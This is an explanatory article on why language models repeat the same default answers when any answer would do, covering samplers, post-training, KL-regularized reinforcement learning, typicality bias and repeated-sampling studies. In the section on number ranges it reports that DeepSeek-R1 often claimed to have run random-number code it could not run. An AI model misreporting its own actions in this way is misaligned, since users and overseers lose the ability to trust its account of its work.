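# What language models pick when any answer would do, and what it shows about their training

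## How a language model makes a choice that nothing in the request settles

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most requests limit the acceptable answers. For example, a sum has only one correct result, and a sentence has a handful of good translations. A choice is underdetermined when the request leaves several answers equally acceptable, as "pick a number", "name a country" and "write a story" do. Language models tend to return the same few answers to such requests, even though they could vary widely. The answer a model gives most often is its default.

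Google publishes the weights (the numbers set by training) of a small model, gemma-3-4b-it, so anyone can compute the model's probabilities directly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked it for a random integer between 1 and 30 and found that it gave 17 a probability of 99.7%. In a fair draw, the probability would be 3.3%.

Nothing in the request favours 17, so the preference must come from the model's training or from the system around the model. This is why such trivial choices interest researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Training can instil unintended habits, and these might show up in answers to questions that have no right answer. Finding the part of training that produced a habit is much harder than noticing the habit.

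### From probabilities to an answer

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. A separate routine, the sampler, picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token. The answer ends when the sampler picks a special stop token.

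The model first gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.55 and 0.45. The order of the tokens stays the same. As the temperature falls towards zero, the sampler takes the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

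Even then the output can vary, as Pozo Ramos warns programmers in *temperature*. Ansari ran the same models on two machines that stored numbers in different formats, and the greedy answers from the two machines agreed in 117 of 125 conditions. Where the two most likely integers were almost tied, a rounding difference was enough to change the answer completely.

Samplers often also truncate the list. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods discard the other tokens and scale up the probabilities of those that remain, so a rare answer can become impossible.

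These settings mostly don't cause the repetition. Ansari found that at temperature 1, top-p sampling at 0.95 made the spread of answers only slightly less even. The largest effect came at temperature 0.7, where truncation raised the share of the most common integer from 58% to 80% for one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and cut the number of integers it could return from 30 to 5. Users can barely change these settings on some newer commercial models. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, customers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud must keep the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.99 or above.

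Those newer models bring a different complication. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers that they cannot switch off the model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before it answers. The sampler draws that reasoning token by token too. The probability of 17 then becomes an average over every line of reasoning $r$ that might come first:

$$P(17) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(17 \mid r)$$

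The answers may spread out if the reasoning varies between runs, but they will not if it always reaches the same conclusion about which numbers look random. Ansari turned reasoning off for the Qwen3 models, so those figures may not describe the same models in ordinary use.

### Three kinds of open request

A user can leave a choice open by asking for a random item, by asking for any item of some kind, or by omitting a detail the answer needs. Studies of defaults use all three kinds of request, and a lopsided result means something different in each.

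When a user asks for a random number or a coin flip, the model should give every option an equal chance (a uniform distribution), because the user needs the result to be fair or unpredictable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model returned heads in 85% of 200 calls. If two people used that model to settle a dispute, the result would be unfair to the one who picked tails.

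"Name a country" has no such requirement. Ansari applies the uniform standard to arbitrary choices in general, arguing that a well-calibrated model would not favour one option without a reason. That seems too strong here. A user who wants one example country loses nothing if the model would also name France for everyone else. Any harm would be to users as a whole, who all see the same example, and it is far from obvious that naming Nauru as often as India would serve them better. Weighting countries by population or familiarity could be just as sensible.

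A request for a story doesn't specify the hero's name, and choosing uniformly among possible names barely makes sense here. The name has to suit the period, the place and the tone, most of which the model is also making up. Nobody can list every acceptable name, and an even draw from all recorded names would mostly produce obscure ones. It is better to compare the model's names with the variety found in stories by different human writers. A model's default names are also easy to miss, because each story reads well on its own and the repetition is visible only when someone compares many stories.

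When a user asks for a random choice, a model that picks some answers more often than others is making an error. The same unevenness in choosing an example country or a hero's name still needs explaining, but it may be harmless.

### Where a default could come from

A training pressure is anything in training that makes one answer more likely than another. Developers train a model in stages, and each stage can add its own pressures.

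Training starts with an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. A model that has learned only to predict this text is a base model. It learns which patterns are common, such as which numbers tend to follow the words "pick a random number", which countries writers use as examples, and which names they give heroes. Since the text comes from many authors, a base model might be expected to reproduce the variety in their choices as well as their favourites.

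Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. There are far fewer of these examples than documents in the first stage, so their writers' habits have more influence. If a small team wrote the sample stories, the model could pick up the team's taste in names. Developers also use answers written by earlier models, so a default can pass from one model to the next without anyone having chosen it.

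In the next stage, preference tuning, people or a model used in their place compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer with a single number, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Both methods pass the raters' tastes on to the assistant. One that matters for defaults is typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text when two answers are equally good.

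In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the ones that scored well. RLHF works this way, but developers also use scores from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including features nobody intended to reward. If answers with a certain turn of phrase score slightly higher, for good reasons or bad, the model will become more likely to use that phrase. To stop the model drifting too far, developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values.

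These pressures all act on the same weights, and the finished model's answer doesn't show which stage of training produced it. A 99.7% preference for 17 could come from a slight preference in web text that later training amplified, or it could equally come from a few dozen fine-tuning examples.

Some influences on the choice lie outside the model's weights. One is the sampler, and another is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's message. Every probability the model computes depends on the system prompt, so a persona, a date or a sample name in it can affect what the model picks when the request leaves the choice open. The same model may therefore have one default on a company's website and another through its programming interface.

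The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also affects the choice. If it splits numbers into single digits, the model must choose the first digit of 17 before the second. To draw evenly from 1 to 30, the model must then give an opening 1 a probability of 11/30, because eleven of the thirty numbers begin with 1. An opening 2 also needs 11/30, an opening 3 needs 2/30, and each digit from 4 to 9 needs 1/30. A model that gave all nine opening digits the same probability would be far from uniform over the numbers.

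Tokenizers can also mislead researchers. Most have separate tokens for "17" with and without a leading space, so a researcher who scores only one gets a plausible but wrong probability. Ansari adds the two probabilities, then multiplies the sum by the probability that the model stops there. Without the second step, the probability of "1" would include every answer that begins with 1.

### Measuring concentration

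Concentration is how much of a model's probability falls on a few of the acceptable answers. The simplest measure is the share of the default. A fuller one is total variation distance, which compares the whole distribution with the uniform one. For $N$ options with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ it is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|p_i - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

In words, it is the share of probability that would have to move to make every option equally likely. With five options, each should have 0.20:

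| Distribution | A | B | C | D | E | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One favourite | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Two favourites | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

In the second row, A's share is 0.40 above an even split and each other option's is 0.10 below. These gaps add up to 0.80, and the distance is half of that, 0.40. The third row has the same distance although its leading answer has a much smaller share, so the default's share is worth reporting alongside the distance. The last row shows the maximum distance, $1 - 1/N$, which rises with the number of options. For thirty integers it is 0.967, and gemma-3-4b-it reaches 0.963.

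Researchers cannot see a closed model's full probabilities, so they ask the same question many times and count the answers. A small sample tends to make the choices look more uneven than they are. If a source picks evenly among five options, five draws will include every option less than 4% of the time, so more than 96% of such experiments would show unevenness that isn't in the source.

### How people pick numbers

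People also pick unevenly, and psychologists documented this long before language models existed. The classic study is Kubovy and Psotka's *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices* (1976). By Ansari's account, they asked 558 passersby for "the first number that comes to mind", from 0 to 9. Combined with the results of three earlier studies, this gave 1,770 answers, of which 28.4% were 7. The question's wording is closer to a request for any one item than to a request for a random number, though later writers often describe it as the latter. It is therefore an imperfect match for the prompts that researchers give to models.

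Kubovy and Psotka suspected that people were trying to look spontaneous, and their follow-up experiments support this. When they changed the range to 6–15, only about 17% of people chose 7, according to the newsletter writer Ian Leslie. The share was much the same when the experimenter mentioned 7 in passing as an example. If people simply liked the number, neither change should have made them choose it less often. Of people choosing in the twenties, 27.7% said 27, but only 15.5% of those choosing in the seventies said 77. The two psychologists thought 77 looked too obvious. They conjectured that 7 seems spontaneous because people rule out the other digits: 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is a midpoint, and the rest are even or multiples of 3.

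Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, put this idea into mathematics. In their model, people judge a number $x$ by how strongly it suggests a random source over one that follows a rule:

$$\text{random}(x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{random})}{P(x \mid \text{regular})}$$

The regular source picks a property, such as being even, a multiple of 3 or an endpoint, and then picks evenly among the digits that have it. Six is one of five even digits and one of three multiples of 3. Seven has none of the listed properties and can be picked only from a catch-all set of all ten digits. The regular source produces 6 about six times as often as 7, so 7 looks more random. The model's ranking of the ten digits had a correlation of 0.99 with the pooled human data. This close match is impressive, but less so because the list of properties drew on Kubovy and Psotka's own explanation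 of those data.

Arithmetic cannot fully explain which numbers people pick. Gauvrit and Delahaye (2011), in *A short note on number preference*, point out that people in Nigeria prefer 9 to 7 and people in Turkey prefer 3, and they argue for combining the arithmetical account with a cultural one. However, the surveys they cite for those two countries measured number preferences, and a favourite number is not quite the same as a random pick.

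In *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, Nelson (2013) asked one group for a random number between 1 and 100 and another for their favourite. The frequencies of the answers in the two groups had a correlation of 0.48. Random picks averaged 46.9 and favourites 30.7. The favourites included 7, 13 and 42, while no number was clearly the most common random pick. The model in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* returned 42 in 78% of calls for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, so its default looks more like a famous number than a typical human random pick.

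According to Leslie, models often pick 7 because people do, and the models learn from text that includes those choices. This could well explain why 7 is the most common pick between 1 and 10, but not why some models pick it so often. In a survey by the polling company YouGov, 33% of Britons picked 7 from that range, so a model that only reproduced their choices would return 7 about a third of the time. The model that favoured 42 returned 7 in 97% of calls. Unless 7 is far more common in written examples than it was in the survey, something in training must have made a common answer nearly certain.

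## Why reward training can turn a slight lean into a fixed answer

Reinforcement learning can make a slightly favoured answer nearly certain. A model trained on reward alone would end up always giving the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. The KL penalty counteracts it, and how much variety survives depends on the penalty's weight.

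### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of an answer $y$ before reinforcement learning, $r(y)$ its reward, and $\beta$ the weight on the KL penalty. Training searches for the new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't moved and grows as it moves away. The two sums combine into

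$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities $\pi^*(y)$ add up to one. Training cannot change it. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best possible model therefore gives each answer its starting probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the rescaling cancels:

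$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a model starts with thirty equally likely numbers, and 17 earns 0.5 more reward than each of the others. The result depends heavily on the KL weight:

| KL weight | Multiplier on 17 | Share of 17 | Share of each other number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 30% | 2.4% |
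| 0.1 | 148 | 84% | 0.56% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.9% | 0.0045% |

The reward lead is the same in every row, but halving the KL weight squares the multiplier, so the share of 17 rises from modest to overwhelming within a narrow range of settings. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. At a KL weight of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward lead of 0.1 makes one answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely at the start.

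### Working backwards to a reward

The same formula runs in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which is the reward that would explain the difference between the two models. Anyone who has both models' probabilities can compute it for a given KL weight $\beta$. Suppose 17 and twenty-nine other numbers started out equally likely, and 17 ended at 99.7% with the others still equally likely. The log of the ratio between 17's probability and each rival's has then grown by about 9.2. This implies a reward lead of 0.92 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 0.092 if $\beta$ is 0.01. If the developer hasn't published $\beta$, the size of the lead remains unknown.

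The second term is constant for a given request, and we can't calculate it from the two models' probabilities. If a developer added 5 to the reward of every answer, every weight and $Z$ would grow by the same factor, and the trained model would be identical. Only differences in reward between answers to the same request are meaningful. $Z$ changes from one request to the next, so we can't compare the implicit reward for "17" with the one for a character's name.

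DPO uses this inversion to replace a separate reward model's score with the implicit reward. Each training example compares two answers to the same request, so the constant cancels.

The implicit reward is harder to interpret outside DPO. It can be computed for any two models, even if they differ only by supervised fine-tuning, so computing it does not show that training used a reward. It matches the real reward only if training used the KL-penalized objective and reached its optimum. Developers often stop training before that point, and some drop the KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 was trained without a KL penalty in its reinforcement learning stage.

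### When answers earn the same reward

In an underdetermined choice, several answers deserve the same reward. The last term of the ratio formula is then zero, and the answers keep their starting proportions whatever the KL weight. If 17 starts out three times as likely as 23, it should still be three times as likely after training.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that KL-regularized reinforcement learning is built to collapse. When rewards differ and the KL penalty is weak, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward answer. Even when rewards are equal, it never makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one. A model with little variety may therefore already be optimal for the objective its developers set, and better optimization would not make its answers more varied.

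The title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is stronger than this second half supports. Equal rewards preserve the starting model's ratios, so a varied model would stay varied. The published abstract says only that common settings "tend to" produce concentrated targets. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since an answer whose probability starts above zero can never fall to exactly zero. Both proofs are correct, but the second guarantees only a probability above zero. In the last row of the table, 23 keeps a probability of 0.0045%, which is too low to be useful to someone who wants a random number.

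In practice, when answers earn equal rewards, models narrow their choices further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned nothing. Across a range of KL weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving the same number every time. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. A few settled on 2, and those runs cannot have reached the optimum, because with equal rewards no KL weight makes the less likely number the favourite there.

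Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. In a simplified model without the penalty, the ratio of two answers changes over training time $t$ according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = p_a A_a - p_b A_b$$

where $p_a$ is the current probability of answer $a$, and $A_a$ is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model answers 1 in 40% of cases, 2 in 20%, and something malformed in the other 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both numbers are 0.4 above it. The push on 1 is then $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and the push on 2 is 0.08. The more common number pulls ahead although the two earn the same reward, and its lead makes the next push larger still. A run of luck early in training could put 2 in front instead.

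If every answer the model gave earned the same reward, each $A$ would be zero and nothing would change, so the equation from Sinha and colleagues doesn't quite support their claim that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards. The loop continues only while the model gives some worse answers, and it weakens as those become rarer. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back towards its starting value. Still, a model usually makes plenty of mistakes early in training, and a favourite could become established then.

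Ordinary rewards also fail to protect variety for a simpler reason, which is that they score one answer at a time. Since 17 is a valid random number, each 17 scores well even if the model gives it too often. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, changed the reward so that an answer scored well if the other answers in its batch gave it less often than they should have, and badly if they gave it too often. They then asked a small Qwen model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model's probability of heads was 67.8% before this training and 4.1% after it. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model's choices more accurate when the reward takes frequency into account.

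### Typicality bias

Typicality bias can give two answers of equal quality different rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to people's liking for what is easy to process and resembles what they have seen before. They write the reward as

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

where $u(y)$ is the answer's true quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. With this reward, the optimum becomes

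$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Each answer's final probability is then proportional to its base probability raised to the power $\gamma$, which is above 1 whenever raters have the bias. For a one-token answer, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$, but the change is in the weights, so a user who samples at temperature 1 still gets the narrower range of answers.

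If a base model gives one option a 15% probability and each of ten others 8.5%, the first option is 1.76 times as likely as any other. Few people would notice that difference in a handful of answers. Raising the probabilities to the power of 5 and rescaling them to sum to 100% makes the first option about 17 times as likely as any other and gives it a 63% share. A power of 10 makes it about 293 times as likely, with a 97% share. If $\alpha$ is 0.57, KL weights of about 0.14 and 0.06 would produce those two powers.

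That value of $\alpha$ comes from a test on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. It did more often than expected by chance. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average log-probability gap to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

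In a broader check of five smaller base models and four sets of preference data, the preferred answer was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 labeled one of the sets, so a model used as a rater can also lean toward more probable answers.

These tests make it quite believable that raters have some preference for familiar text, but the size of that preference when any answer would do is much less certain. Of two equally correct answers, the more probable one may also have been clearer or better organised, and raters who chose it for that reason would have produced the same estimate. The researchers also averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, while the formula uses the total. The two agree for an answer of one token, but for an answer of 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average amounts to only about 0.003 on the total. Finally, HelpSteer contains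 ordinary assistant replies, so the bonus that raters would give to a bare "17" could be quite different.

The clean power law also assumes that reinforcement learning starts from the base model. In the usual order of training it starts after SFT. If familiarity follows the base model but training starts from the SFT model, equally good answers end up with

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

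A habit learned from the fine-tuning examples remains in the first factor. The second factor strengthens the habit if the base model also has it, and weakens it otherwise.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that is mathematically a typicality bias in reverse. For every answer above a quality threshold, they subtract $\beta\log\pi_0(y)$ from the reward and add a constant. This sets $\alpha$ to $-\beta$ and the power to zero, so equally good answers above the threshold become equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this change ended close to an even split.

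### Asking the model for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a joke, but a set of several when the user asks for a distribution.

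Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and gave only one other state. With verbalized sampling, 100 answers covered 20 states and included California five times. Verbalized sampling also brought several models' simulated die rolls closer to those of a fair die, reducing the average KL divergence from 0.926 to 0.027.

Most of this gain comes from asking for several answers at once. Asking for a plain list without probabilities lowered the die figure to 0.058. On 40 open questions such as the one about states, the models on average covered 10% of the valid answers when asked directly, 64% with a list and 67% with verbalized sampling. A model that avoids repeating itself within a list would improve this way whatever caused its default answer, so the remedy's success is weak evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing.

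The stated probabilities match the frequencies of the states in RedPajama, a large collection of web text, more closely than a plain list does. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Claude 4 Sonnet, against 0.44 for a plain list. RedPajama is only a stand-in for the text these models learned from. Even so, the tuned models seem to have kept a fair amount of information about how common each answer is, although their direct answers no longer reflect it.

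The method helps smaller models less, and other work found little benefit from prompting. Arabi and colleagues tried several training-free fixes on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the best removed only 19% of the error. The model could usually describe the distribution it should sample from, but its probabilities were still wrong.

### Narrowing without a reward

Supervised fine-tuning can create a default without rewards or raters. The model that best fits the examples gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the examples. If eight out of ten examples that pick a number pick 17, that model gives 17 a probability of 80%.

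A small set of examples can narrow a model's answers even when the examples come from a fair source. Suppose ten examples are drawn at random from thirty equally likely numbers, and a model reproduces their frequencies exactly. Two of the model's answers would match 13% of the time on average, compared with 3.3% for the fair source. A source with about eight equally likely options would have the same matching rate. Chance would determine which numbers became favourites.

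Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use this matching probability to compare models with people. They prove that random variation between small samples always adds to the narrowing, but that the model's starting point can have the opposite effect, so SFT is not inherently narrowing. In one experiment, they fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three social surveys. Three of the models began with matching probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and with enough examples all four came close to it. Those examples came from many different people, however, and more examples from a single model with a strong default would only have fixed that default more firmly.

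Other researchers are less optimistic about ordinary SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirm that a model's answers become less varied after SFT. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the examples and forgetting what the base model knew. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, report that the standard training loss often makes a model concentrate too much on particular responses.

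The range of sources may matter most. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 across fifteen tasks. After SFT, the version trained on the written reasoning of just two other models had 62% less diversity of meaning than the base model, while the version trained on a broader mix had 38% less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources, because the second version started from the first one's SFT weights and so partly recovered from an earlier loss.

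### Predictions that separate the accounts

Researchers can test these explanations against each other by checking whether the tuned model's default matches the base model's, when the narrowing appears, and how reward models score the default.

| Explanation | Tuned default | When narrowing appears | Reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer familiar text | The base model's default | Preference tuning | Higher for whatever the base model favours |
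| The reward favours one answer for some other reason | Can differ from the base model's | Preference tuning or later reinforcement learning | Higher for the default |
| SFT used few or similar examples | Whatever is common in the examples | SFT | No lead needed |
| Training amplifies an early favourite among tied answers | Usually the favourite when reinforcement learning starts | Reinforcement learning | Tied |

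If the base model and the trained model have different defaults, that counts against typicality bias, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. A higher reward for one answer can change the order. Suppose the base model gives one answer 20% and another 5%, and the rarer one earns 0.1 more reward. By the ratio formula, the rarer answer becomes the more likely one at any KL weight below about 0.07. Matching defaults are harder to interpret, because three of the four explanations easily allow a match and the fourth doesn't rule it out.

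However, a base model may not have a single default to compare with. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) used 100 differently worded lead-ins for each random choice, and the base models' preferences varied widely with the wording. After SFT the wording hardly mattered, and the answers followed a distribution that one of the lead-ins had already produced in the base model. A researcher who tries one lead-in could therefore report a mismatch that another would remove, but trying 100 and keeping the closest biases the comparison toward a match.

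Studies disagree about when variety is lost. Samanta and colleagues saw it collapse at SFT, with later stages mostly making the favored answers more likely. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Different training data could explain both results. Even if variety clearly drops at SFT, a reward could still be the original cause. One of Olmo 3's two teachers was DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT could have copied a default that a reward had created.

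The most direct check is to have the reward model score "17" and "23" as replies to the same request. If the default scores higher, the reward could have contributed to the preference, and the KL weight determines whether the lead was large enough. For a number to go from being as likely as each of twenty-nine others to a probability of 99.7%, its lead must be about 9.2 times the KL weight. If the reward model that the developers used gives the default no lead, its scores alone cannot explain the preference. The remaining explanations would be the fine-tuning examples and the amplification of an early favourite, which researchers can tell apart if the developer has published the weights from each stage.

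## Repeated sampling of numbers, coins and letters

When researchers can't see a model's probabilities, they repeat a request and count the answers. They start a fresh conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, then compare the counts with what a fair source would produce.

Many use the chi-square statistic, which adds up the gaps between each option's observed count $O_i$ and its expected count $E_i$:

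$$\chi^2=\sum_i \frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Suppose a model answers 7 in 194 of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 10. A fair source would give each number 20 times on average, so the 7s alone add $174^2/20$, or about 1,514, to the chi-squared statistic. With ten options, a fair source gives a statistic above 17 only 5% of the time. With a large enough sample, the test will also detect a bias too small to matter, so the favourite's share of the answers is usually more informative than the test result.

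The first tests were informal. In October 2023, LenioLabs found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo picked 42 most often. By April 2024, according to *LLMs have favorites numbers*, GPT-3.5 Turbo most often picked 47, Claude 3 Haiku 42 and Gemini 1.0 Pro 72.

### Favourites by range and format

In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) tested six models in seven languages at six temperatures. He asked for a number from 1 to 5, from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100, with 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in all. The usual answers were 3 and 4 from 1 to 5, 5 and 7 from 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 from 1 to 100. The models rarely picked numbers near the ends of the ranges.

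Because 100 calls may seem too few for 100 options, he repeated one test with 1,000. At a temperature of 0.8, GPT-4o-mini gave 8 different numbers in 100 calls and only 10 in 1,000. Uniform random picks would average 63 different numbers in 100 calls and almost all 100 in 1,000.

One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning before answering. It considered dice, the date and the digits of π, and sometimes went through about 40 candidate numbers in one call. In more than 60% of the samples it proposed using Python's random number function, and it often claimed to have run the code, though it had no way to do so. Its final answer often differed from the number it had settled on in its reasoning. Its answers were still about as uneven as the other models'. Results can be worse without reasoning. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning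 off in Qwen3-8B, and it returned 42 every time they asked for a number from 1 to 100.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compares five formats, with 200 calls to GPT-4o for each. Four of them have a countable set of options:

| Request | Most common answer | Share | Options used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 15 of 100 |
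| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 4 of 10 |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 16 of 26 |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 2 of 2 |

In the fifth format, a decimal between 0 and 1, the answers averaged 0.55 and all fell between 0.27 and 0.76. About half of uniformly random numbers would fall outside that range.

When the researchers told the model not to pick 42, it never did, and it gave 37 in 52% of calls. When told not to pick 7, it gave 3 in 71% of calls. Its preference for a single answer therefore doesn't depend on one famous number. 37 may already have been the second most common answer before the ban. If it made up about 12% of answers then, removing 42 and rescaling the rest would raise it to 52%. The model's choices were more spread out for letters. When told not to pick G, it picked K most often, but in only 16% of calls, and it used 22 of the 25 remaining letters.

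The same researchers then asked five other models for a number from 1 to 100:

| Model | Most common answer | Share | Different answers in 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

A fair source would average 87 different numbers in 200 calls and would rarely give any one of them more than 4% of the time. GPT-5.4 is still not that varied, but it is much closer than the other models, so post-training doesn't always leave a model with a near-certain answer.

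Newer models also repeat themselves on longer answers. For *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked each of six models 200 times for six numbers between 1 and 49, on 1 September 2026. There are almost 14 million possible tickets, and 200 fair draws would include a repeat only about once in 700 experiments. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different tickets. Each model's most common ticket made up between 22.5% and 68% of its answers, and the lowest number on that ticket was 7 for all six models. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that sells measurements of how brands appear in AI answers, but he published the raw answers for others to check.

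### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A model can use the probabilities it is given and still fail to sample from them. The KAIST researchers who ran the five-format test also asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model had clearly used the instruction, but it gave the likelier option every time. This gives the best chance of guessing a single draw correctly, but it doesn't produce a 70/30 split over 200 draws.

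When the model was asked for one answer at a time, the average total variation distance between its answers and the target never fell below 0.43 across five target distributions. This held for all eight ways of asking that were tried, such as showing the model its past errors or giving it examples in the right proportions. The distance fell to 0.03 when the model was asked instead for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities themselves.

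Under one of the failed prompts, the model had to think of a number between 0 and 1 and then look up which option's range contained it. For the 70/30 target, A covers everything up to 0.7. The model's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so a correct lookup gave A every time. The procedure would have worked if the model could produce random numbers.

The lists aren't random either. In ten lists for the same target, the answers came in almost the same order each time. The model seems to write a sequence with the right proportions, much as a person might write "heads, tails, heads, tails". If the list has only one entry, the model fails as it did when asked for a single answer.

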